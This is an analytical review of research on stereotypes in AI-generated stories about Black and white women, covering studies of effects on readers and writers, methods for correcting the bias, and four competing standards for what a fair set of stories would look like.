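The closest experiments are about gender. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 adults. Participants looked at photographs of 24 young white men and women and chose the traits that best fitted their first impression of each. Other people had already rated every trait on a five-point scale from strongly associated with women to strongly associated with men. A participant's bias was the average rating of the traits they chose for men minus the average for those they chose for women.

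Participants then judged 24 new faces with advice that they believed came from an AI system. In the last two experiments, the advice was a description of about 30 words written by GPT-3.5. The researchers gave the model three traits to use in each description, which let them control the stereotypes. One group read descriptions that reinforced gender stereotypes, another read descriptions that reversed them, and a third read neutral ones.

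| Descriptions | Experiment 3 (192 people) | Experiment 4 (196 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced stereotypes | Bias grew, to 51% of the bias in the advice | Bias grew, to 51% |
| Reversed stereotypes | Bias reversed, to 45% of the bias in the advice | Bias reversed, to 40% |
| Neutral | No detectable bias | Some bias remained |

The percentages compare participants' choices with the advice. If the traits in the advice differed by 2 points between men and women, and a participant's choices differed by 1 point, the figure would be 50 per cent. The effects are large, with the average bias of any two groups differing by at least 1.68 standard deviations in both experiments.

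The results show that people follow this kind of advice, but not that they learn stereotypes from it. Someone who reads that a stranger is nurturing has a reason to call that stranger nurturing. To show that they had learned a stereotype, they would have to apply it to another woman without advice from the AI. Participants could also have copied their answers, because the description stayed on the screen while they chose, and in experiment 3 it usually contained at least two of the words they could choose from. But copying can't explain all of the results. In experiment 4, GPT-3.5 could paraphrase, and its descriptions based on masculine traits repeated only about one of the three words on average, yet the effects were much the same.

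*The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (Vassel, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Vicente and Matute in which people kept reproducing an AI system's bias after they had stopped using the system.

Allan and colleagues conclude that people accept advice that challenges a stereotype less readily than advice that reinforces it. In experiment 2, which used single words as advice, measured acceptance was 46 per cent for reinforcing advice and 29 per cent for challenging advice. But both figures include participants' initial bias, which raises the first and lowers the second. If that bias equalled 10 per cent of the bias in the advice, reinforcing advice would have moved people by 36 percentage points and challenging advice by 39. Participants followed challenging advice less often when the face was a man's, which is better evidence of resistance. When the face was a woman's,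 they accepted challenging advice as readily as stereotypical advice.

It is unclear how much of this applies to stories about Black women, because the experiments used only white faces and the researchers planted the stereotypes. Fiction also differs from advice because readers know that Ana is invented. This might make them less likely to draw conclusions about real women, or less critical of what they read.

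An experiment could partly settle how these stories affect readers. One group would read a dozen typical generated stories, and another would read a dozen in which the Black and white heroines' plots were swapped. A week later, both groups would judge Black and white women they didn't know, for example by estimating how much help each would need after losing her job. With about 400 readers in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

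### Stereotype threat

Shieh and colleagues, who collected the 500,000 American stories, suggest that such stories could hurt readers through stereotype threat, the fear of being judged by, or of confirming, a negative stereotype about one's own group. For example, a girl called Maria might read in class about a struggling student with her name and be reminded that some people expect Latina girls to do badly at school. During a difficult test, she might then worry about proving them right, which would distract her from the questions and lower her score.

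Vassel and colleagues develop this argument using the 150,000 classroom stories from the same collection. They deliberately looked for the worst examples and discussed what psychologists have found about similar portrayals elsewhere. In one story, a Native American student called Ben "defied stereotypes" by excelling in economics, which presents his success as an exception. Vassel and colleagues did not have students read the stories, and they call for research to measure the effects.

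Stereotype threat is also a poor explanation of how the "strong Black woman" might cause harm. The theory concerns unflattering stereotypes, usually about ability, whereas the typical Black heroine is capable and admired. The theory fits stories about struggling students better, but those stories seldom included women with distinctively Black names. The three names that Vassel and colleagues examine in detail are Maria, Sarah and Priya.

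Recent tests have also found little support for the theory. For the *Registered Replication Report* (2026), Stoevenbelt and colleagues had eight laboratories repeat a 2005 experiment by Johns, Schmader and Martens. In the original, women did worse on a mathematics test when the researchers presented it as a measure of gender differences. The estimated effect, based on only 45 women, was 0.82 standard deviations, which would put the average woman in that group below about 79 per cent of the comparison group. Among the 822 women in the replication, the effect was 0.006 standard deviations, and the margin of error excludes effects larger than about 0.15. A large preregistered study of Dutch schoolgirls also found no overall effect on their mathematics scores.

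The evidence about Black students is less clear. Alston, Darity and colleagues repeated the design of earlier experiments at a historically Black university in the United States and found no effect on performance, whether the experimenter was a Black woman or a white man. However, students might feel less threatened there than at a mostly white university.

Older results are mixed too. According to the *Protocol for a meta-analysis of stereotype threat in African Americans*, a 2024 plan for combining the existing studies, only 78 of the 181 effects in an earlier review were statistically significant. If there were no effect and researchers published every result, about 9 would be significant by chance. But small studies often miss real effects, and researchers are more likely to publish positive results, so this count can't establish whether the effect is real.

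Murphy, a psychologist who has studied stereotype threat for more than twenty years, defends the theory in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. She argues that the threat is the experience of worrying about a stereotype and that lower test scores are only one possible result. She adds that stereotypes about women and mathematics have weakened, and that a meta-analysis accepted for publication still finds effects for race. She reports that perhaps the largest test with Black students is still in progress. This is probably the Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005*, which planned to recruit about 2,700 Black students at 27 sites and compare several ways of raising and lowering the threat.

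If Murphy is right about the experience, a story could hurt a reader without affecting her schoolwork, so test scores would miss the harm. Researchers would do better to ask Black women how they felt after reading the stories, and whether they thought other people would judge them by such portrayals.

### Pressure to be strong

A flattering stereotype might do harm by setting a standard that people feel they must meet. Vassel and colleagues suggest that Asian students may feel distressed or singled out if they don't live up to characters like Priya, who is usually a star student. Black women might similarly feel pressure to cope with everything.

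Psychologists have studied this pressure as the "Superwoman Schema", which has five parts: feeling obliged to show strength, to suppress emotions and to help others, resisting vulnerability, and being intensely motivated to succeed despite limited resources. In *Contextualizing Help-Seeking Attitudes and Help-Seeking Intention*, Nelson, Gebretensay and colleagues (2024) asked 167 Black women in college how well each part described them and whether they would seek professional help for a mental health concern.

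| Part of the ideal | Correlation with intending to seek help |
|---|---|
| Resisting vulnerability | −0.27 |
| Suppressing emotions | −0.26 |
| Helping others | −0.08 |
| Succeeding despite limited resources | −0.03 |
| Showing strength | −0.02 |

Women who hid their feelings or avoided being vulnerable were less likely to intend to seek help. Both links were modest, each accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation in women's intentions, and they were weaker among women who thought well of professional help. Feeling they had to show strength had almost no link with seeking help, though a sample of this size could miss a correlation weaker than about 0.15.

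Researchers who count words such as "strong" and "resilient" may miss the part of the portrayal most likely to discourage a reader from asking for help. A better measure would be whether a heroine ever admits that she is frightened, cries in front of someone or accepts help. The Brazilian team classed both Amina and Ana as resilient, but by this measure Amina, who is afraid of disappointing her grandmother, is a healthier role model than Ana, who faces the stoning without apparent fear.

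Other studies link parts of the ideal to poorer mental health. In *Gendered Racial Identity, Positive Health Practices, and Mental Health*, Leath, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied stress, anxiety and depression in a national sample of 501 Black women aged 18 to 35. Those who endorsed the Superwoman Schema more strongly tended to have poorer mental health. *The Strong Black Woman Schema and Mental Health* (2025), a study of 135 Black women, suggests that one possible reason is the ideal's effect on women's sense of control over their own lives.

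The ideal of the strong Black woman is linked to benefits as well as harms. In *Are characteristics associated with strong Black womanhood linked to depression*, a 2024 study of older Black women, those who suppressed their anger had more symptoms of depression, but those who felt in control of their lives had fewer. Nelson and colleagues also cite research that links some parts of the Superwoman Schema to resilience and pride.

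These studies can't show that the ideal makes women ill. Discrimination at work might cause a woman both to hide her feelings to protect herself and to become depressed. The studies also don't show that fiction strengthens the ideal. A Black woman may have learned it from her mother, her church and her own experience long before she reads a chatbot's story, so a few more resilient heroines might make little difference. The research is still a good reason to study how these stories affect Black women.

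### What users say about being portrayed

Asking users is a more direct way to find out whether AI portrayals hurt. For *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) held seven focus groups with 20 disabled people in the United States. One participant, Ann, had asked ChatGPT for a Christmas picture of Black women with ornaments. She said it produced "the same type of black women and it didn't sit right with me". To get more varied women, she had to describe them in great detail, which she found "a little weird".

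Ann's complaint is close to the main criticism of the generated stories. She objects that the women in the picture are all alike, not that they are ugly or insulting. She noticed this because one picture showed several women together. With stories, the people most likely to feel this harm would be those who ask for many, such as teachers or Black parents who use a chatbot every night.

Another participant, Michelle, who runs a youth conference, asked for captions and got slang she thought would offend Black young people. She asked for so many new versions that she felt writing the captions herself would have been less work. Sara found that pictures of people usually showed a white man unless she specified otherwise. Tonya, who is Black and has diabetes, felt that answers about her health did not apply to her unless she told the chatbot her race.

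Some experiences were positive. Alexander, an African American man with dyslexia, writes to chatbots in slang and abbreviations. He was glad that they replied in standard English, because he didn't have to change how he wrote to be understood. A critic who saw only the transcript might say the program had erased his way of speaking. Researchers therefore can't assume users will feel hurt wherever a critic finds bias.

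The focus groups show that some people mind these portrayals, but not how many. Johnson and colleagues recruited disabled people from varied backgrounds, and Ann was describing a picture rather than a story. A survey could show Black women several generated stories together and ask which heroines they recognised, liked or were tired of.

### What happens to people who write with AI

The evidence that AI can narrow what people write is stronger, because it comes from experiments. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment with 60 people from India and 58 from the United States. Each wrote in English about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity and a favourite festival, and drafted an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose some participants to receive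 suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept with a single key.

The suggestions led Indian participants to write more like Americans. They chose Western subjects more often, and when they wrote about their own food and festivals, they described them more as an outsider would. The suggestions also saved Americans more effort than they saved Indians. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined user who wants to name the Indian film star Shah Rukh Khan, gets the suggestion "Sylvester Stallone" and accepts it.

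Something similar could happen in fiction. A writer begins a story about a Black woman who is bored at work, the program suggests a sentence about her grandmother's courage, and the writer keeps it because it reads well. But the experiment used short factual pieces and compared nationalities, not races. Its suggestions also appeared whenever a writer paused for a tenth of a second, so they probably had more influence than a chatbot that responds only when asked.

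Writers may not object to such changes. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 10,017 readers rated paragraphs by 1,501 writers, who wrote some alone and had AI generate others, which they could edit. The AI versions made the writers and their opinions seem more alike. Writers who seemed unsure of themselves in their own paragraphs seemed much more confident in the AI versions (by 18.3 points), while those who already seemed confident changed little (by 2.6 points). The main analysis left out the 16 per cent of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, so the effect occurred in text that the writers were content with.

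These paragraphs were opinions, but the result suggests a risk for fiction. A hesitant narrator might become a confident one, and the author might think this an improvement. *Clustering Discourses* found the words "anxious" and "hesitant" mainly in stories about white women. If many authors accepted the same change to their narrators, Black heroines described with these words could become rarer in human fiction too.

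How much AI narrows fiction probably depends on which part of the work people do. For *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), researchers divided story writing into planning, writing, reviewing and revising, then gave one of these tasks to people and the rest to AI. The balance between the stories' creativity and their variety changed with the task people did. In a similar experiment, Black and white authors could use AI to write stories about a Black woman. If those who planned the plot wrote about a wider range of heroines than those who only revised the AI's draft, that would suggest the narrowing begins with the plot.

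## Attempts to correct the stories, and what a fair set would look like

The simplest way to correct a biased story is to ask the model that wrote it to fix it. Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues tried this after their close reading of the 82 stories, though they expected the models to do badly. They asked the model, "Is there any bias in the text?", had it comment on what it found, and then told it to rewrite the text to remove the bias.

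### Asking a model to correct its own story

The published examples all come from *The Journey of Amina*, GPT-4o's story about a woman who leaves her fishing village for Lagos. It opens with Amina on her grandmother's porch, where the depths of the ocean mirror "her own resilience". GPT-4o flagged the word "Atlantic", because readers who didn't know that coast might find the story harder to relate to, and the contrast between the "bustling city" and the village's "dusty roads", because it might imply that cities are better. It didn't flag the grandmother or the resilience.

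The rewrite was blander. "Lagos" became "the city", the dusty roads disappeared, and Amina made clothes instead of stitching together "pieces of other people's dreams". Her future now seemed "beyond reach from her small village", a phrase GPT-4o then flagged too, as negative about rural life. The rewrite did not change the sentence in which Amina wants to set an example to her cousins and the village girls, although the Brazilian researchers had picked it out as typical of how models write about Black women.

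Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues conclude that the models treat almost any specific detail as a possible bias, and that their rewrites mostly paraphrase or delete. The example fits this description. But the comment about the village has more merit than the researchers acknowledge. An African village of dusty roads that offers a young woman no future is a cliché, and GPT-4o may have found a real stereotype that they weren't looking for. Its rewrite, however, kept the stereotype of a village without prospects and deleted the name of the real city.

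The test is too weak to show that models can't recognise the racial pattern. The pattern appears only across many stories, and GPT-4o was given one. A human editor who had read only Amina's story would have no reason to object to her portrayal either. The paper says the researchers had pointed out that the texts were biased before the test, but the published prompts don't mention race, Black women or plots. A model that has to find bias in a harmless paragraph may well pick out the word "Atlantic".

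It would be fairer to show the model ten stories about Black women and ten about white women, and ask it how the two sets differ. Some evidence suggests that models do better when they can see a pattern in their own output. In *B-score* (2025), GPT-4o chose the digit 7 far too often across 1,000 separate conversations, and still chose it about 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1.5. When its earlier answers were in the same conversation, it switched to other digits. Similarly, a user might get more varied heroines by asking for 20 stories in one conversation. But plots are more complicated than digits, and the model might instead use the first story as a template for the rest.

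### Using the model's own explanations

*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* tests a method called Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Explanations (BAME), which gives the model information about many stories at once. The researchers first ask the model for 24 stories about meeting professionals in one field, such as management or food service, and count the characters by gender and ethnicity. They then show the model the counts and ask it to explain them and identify which words in the prompt influenced the result. Finally, they request 24 new stories with balanced numbers and include the explanation in the prompt.

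They did this for 25 fields with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo. For comparison, they used one prompt that didn't ask for balance and another that asked for it without explanation. The models wrote 5,400 stories in all, most of them one to three sentences long.

The table shows the percentage of fields in which exactly 12 of the 24 characters were women.

| Model | No request for balance | Plain request | Request with explanation |
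|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

By this measure, the explanations helped only Claude. Llama did better with the plain request, and GPT-4 Turbo did worse with an explanation than with no request. The overall totals needed little correction, since 51.5 per cent of each model's characters were women before any request.

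Ethnicity was less balanced. The researchers wanted a quarter of the characters to be of European descent, a quarter African, a quarter Asian or Pacific Islander, and a quarter Latino. The models wrote too many Asian characters and too few African and Latino ones. To measure the gap, the researchers used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the actual and target shares, ignoring minus signs:

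TVD = ½ × Σ |actual share − target share|

Suppose half the characters in a batch are Asian, a quarter European, an eighth African and an eighth Latino. These shares differ from an equal split by 25, 0, 12.5 and 12.5 percentage points. The distance is half the sum of these differences, or 25 per cent, which means that a quarter of the characters, or six out of 24, would have to change group to meet the target. For GPT-4 Turbo, the distance fell from 23.5 per cent without a request for balance to 20.3 per cent with an explanation, an improvement of less than one character per batch.

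Claude and Llama showed more improvement when the researchers measured ethnicity and gender together. They divided each combination's share by its target, so a score of 1 for African women would mean their share matched the target. Claude's scores ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 with the plain request and from 0.7 to 1.3 with explanations. Llama's range narrowed from 0.6–1.8 to 0.85–1.3, while GPT-4 Turbo's hardly changed, going from 0.65–2.0 to 0.63–1.8.

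The explanations may not have caused this. The final prompt also asked for balanced genders "within each ethnicity", which the plain request did not, and that phrase alone could have evened out the combinations. Some explanations also contained little that a model could use. GPT-4 Turbo attributed its characters to an effort to be diverse, and in one case it replied that it couldn't see the stories.

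The researchers also report that common words for Asian characters changed from ones such as "explained", "patient" and "discussed" in Claude's original stories to ones such as "implemented", "optimized" and "led" in the corrected stories. They interpret this as a move towards agency and leadership. This is encouraging, but "optimized" could equally be business jargon introduced by the longer prompt.

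A racially balanced set of characters can still be stereotyped. In the researchers' sample of Llama's original stories about food, a Mexican baker has a secret for making flaky croissants. In the corrected sample, a Mexican American baker makes empanadas, a Nigerian caterer is popular for her jollof rice, and a Black American chef serves fried chicken and waffles at a soul food restaurant. Claude's samples change in the opposite direction, with an Ethiopian American who makes injera in the original and an Asian woman who makes sugar sculptures in the corrected version. These samples are too few to show which change is typical. But in *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a similar problem with gender. Women outnumbered men across occupations in generated biographies and personas, yet the models still described women and men differently.

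For stories about Black heroines, the main limitation of balancing a cast is that a prompt for a Black woman already settles who appears, while the complaint is about what happens to her. Someone could adapt BAME to count plots instead of people and then tell the model, for example, that 20 of its 24 Black heroines had overcome hardship, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### Changing how the model generates text

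Other remedies adjust the model instead of the prompt. The easiest is to raise the temperature. In *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, Lee (2025) tested this on stories about Black and white women and men. Lee gave 60 computer-generated faces to GPT-4o mini and collected 50 stories of about 50 words for each, at five temperatures from 0 to 2 and five values of top-p, the cut-off for unlikely words.

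Stories about Black people were more alike than stories about white people at every temperature up to 1.5, by at least 0.05 standard deviations. At a temperature of 2, the difference reversed. That setting is a poor fix, because stories about every group grew more varied up to 1.5 but became more alike at 2. This may be because text at so high a temperature degenerates into jumbled words, and jumbled texts resemble each other. Stories about women were more alike than stories about men at all five temperatures, by at least 0.26 standard deviations. Both gaps persisted at every value of top-p.

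Developers can also choose a character's identity before the model writes the story. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) tests ways of doing this for gender in diffusion language models, which fill in the gaps in a text in varying order instead of from left to right. The study uses stories about 60 occupations. One of its checks, which would also be useful for race, counts how many stories describe the protagonist's gender as unusual. A model might write the kind of ordinary character critics want, such as a Black woman who is bored with her accounting job, but keep mentioning how rare Black women are in the profession.

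A more ambitious remedy, activation steering, changes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In a common version, researchers run two contrasting kinds of text through the model, such as biased and unbiased sentences, and average the internal numbers for each kind. The difference between the averages is a list of numbers, *v*, which they add back while the model writes:

new activations = old activations + β × *v*

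The number β sets how hard they push. This requires no retraining, and developers can adjust it or turn it off.

Steering has reduced racial bias more than other methods on some measures. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), it reduced bias against the dialect more than prompting did in all six models tested. It also did better than LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. On one measure, based on the probabilities the models assigned, bias fell by 7 to 21 per cent, so most of it remained. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) applied steering to race, gender and sexuality, and reports improvements on two sets of test questions unrelated to the training examples. *DSO* (2025) applied a related method to gender and occupation, altering less than 0.005 per cent of the model's parameters, but left out race for lack of suitable pictures.

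None of these results is about fiction, which also has to be worth reading. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) presents some of its altered sentences as successes. In one, the steered model completed "Women are not suitable for" with "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be". The sentence is no longer recognisably sexist, but it also has no clear meaning.

Choosing the direction of the push would also be difficult. A direction based on the difference between stories about Black women and stories about white women would include hardship and ancestors, but also skin, hair, names and places. Pushing against all of it might turn Black characters into white ones. It would make more sense to contrast two sets of stories about Black women, one about overcoming hardship and one about ordinary life.

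The right correction also depends on the kind of text. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) found that biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters written by three models used markedly less language of agency for Black women than for other people. Steering a model towards strength and leadership might improve its references for Black women, but in short stories it would produce more of the heroines that the Brazilian researchers complain about.

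### When neutrality removes a group

Another response to bias is to stop mentioning identity at all. In *Neutrality Bites*, a study of animal stories, Finkley and colleagues argue that this can erase the people it was meant to protect. They compared six models with 1,327 people who had completed almost the same story, about an animal that arrives at a river. The table includes only the models' river stories, to match the human ones.

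| Writers | Female | Male | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| Six models | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |

The models wrote gender-neutral characters more often than people did. Female characters were 79 per cent rarer in the models' stories than in people's, while male characters were only 21 per cent rarer. Mistral Medium wrote nine female animals in 4,200 stories across all four settings, and all nine were cats. Almost none of the neutral characters were explicitly non-binary. Only two of the 23,800 stories used "they" for a single character, and one of those was a human side character.

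In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), senior researcher Melanie Walsh hypothesizes that the models do this because companies use neutrality to avoid gender bias, but she adds that outsiders "can only poke at" the models.

Leaving animals ungendered doesn't by itself make a model favour male characters. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model, with 85 per cent of its animals ungendered, yet 22 per cent of the animals it did gender were female, close to the 25 per cent in people's stories. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral, and fewer than 3 per cent of its gendered animals were female. But neutrality can make a preference for males harder to notice, because a parent who reads mostly about animals called "it" may not realise that nearly all the others are "he". Even in OLMo 3's stories, a child would seldom meet a female animal, because only 3 per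 cent of the stories had one.

Finkley and colleagues extend their warning to race but didn't test it for race. GPT-4o's correction of Amina's story is a small example of what they warn about, since it dealt with a possible bias by deleting Lagos. If a model also deleted the heroine's name and skin colour, many readers would probably picture a white woman. Finkley and colleagues recommend spreading identities more evenly among characters instead of removing them.

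### Four standards for a fair set of stories

Correcting the stories requires deciding what they should be like, and researchers disagree about this. Their standards lead to different answers even for a prompt as simple as "Write a story about a Black woman in Salvador." Salvador, a mostly Black city in Brazil, is the setting of Sabiá-3's story about Yara and her capoeira.

Bonil, Gondim and colleagues' standard is that stories about Black and white women should be equivalent. To apply it, we would also ask for stories about a white woman in Salvador and compare the two sets. If many of the white heroines opened restaurants or left their husbands, many of the Black heroines should too. Yara's story would be a problem only if white heroines hardly ever had a life like hers, or Black heroines hardly ever had a different one.

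But race does affect people's lives in Salvador. A security guard is more likely to follow a Black woman around a shop than a white one, and stories that showed this happening equally often to both would be false. A model could also meet the standard by giving every heroine Emily's life, which would make the white plot the norm for everyone. Bonil, Gondim and colleagues could reply that they want an equivalent range of lives, not identical ones. This is more reasonable, but a developer still wouldn't know how large a difference is acceptable.

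**Equal variety.** A less demanding standard is that Black heroines should differ from one another as much as white heroines do. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) supports the idea behind this standard, treating the flattening of a group as a form of essentialism that is especially harmful to groups long portrayed as one-dimensional. A character like Yara would be acceptable if other Black heroines were different from her, for example a dentist with a gambling problem. Nobody would have to decide which plots are good for Black women, and researchers could measure variety with the similarity scores they already use.

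A varied set of stereotypes could still do well on those scores. Stories about a capoeira teacher, a priestess, a maid and a woman who sells bean fritters in the street would be quite different, but all four characters are stereotypes. Developers could also close the gap by making the stories about white women less varied. Something similar happened in Lee's experiment, where a lower top-p reduced the racial difference but made the stories about all groups more alike. A sensible version of the standard would therefore require a minimum amount of variety for every group, and someone would also need to read the stories.

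We could instead judge the stories by their fidelity to social reality, comparing the heroines with the women who live in Salvador. Shieh and colleagues made a similar comparison for the number of characters when they measured omission against the US population. For Salvador, the heroines' jobs, incomes, religions and families would have to match survey data. Many heroines would be cashiers, students or nurses, and none would be sorceresses. The share who practise capoeira would be about the same as among women in the city.

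Stories that accurately depict an unequal city would reproduce its inequality. Black heroines would have badly paid jobs more often than white heroines, and a reader could still absorb the ranking that critics of the stories want to remove. The BAME researchers chose equal shares over proportional ones partly for this reason. Their target would suit Salvador badly, though, since a quarter of the characters would be Asian or Pacific Islanders. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), which proposes measuring generated stories against a chosen target, presents equal shares as something "one could argue" for, not as the only fair choice. Surveys also record facts such as how many women in Salvador are nurses, but leave out much of what fiction is about, such as whom those women secretly love.

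One standard for a fair set is to portray people as members of their group would choose. Black women in Salvador may be best placed to judge Yara, since they would know whether capoeira is a cliché there, a source of pride or both. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021) draws on feminist writing that treats self-representation as essential to breaking down dominant portrayals. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024) studied how users of different genders and nationalities experienced an image generator's output. For stories, a developer could pay women in Salvador to write examples for the model to learn from, or to choose among its drafts.

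The women would not all make the same choice. A woman who teaches capoeira might love Yara, while her daughter, an accountant, might be sick of her. If the developer trained the model only on the majority's favourite, the model would keep writing that heroine, and the daughter would be no better off. It would be better to keep the minority's choices in the training examples, in proportion to how many women made them.

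Most of the women might still choose strong, inspiring heroines with wise grandmothers. This is quite likely, since some research links parts of the "strong Black woman" ideal to pride. Much of what the Brazilian researchers criticise would then meet the standard. The researchers could answer, as Lélia Gonzalez did about Carnival, that people can enjoy a portrayal that harms them. But they would need evidence of harm to justify overruling the women whose portrayal they set out to improve.
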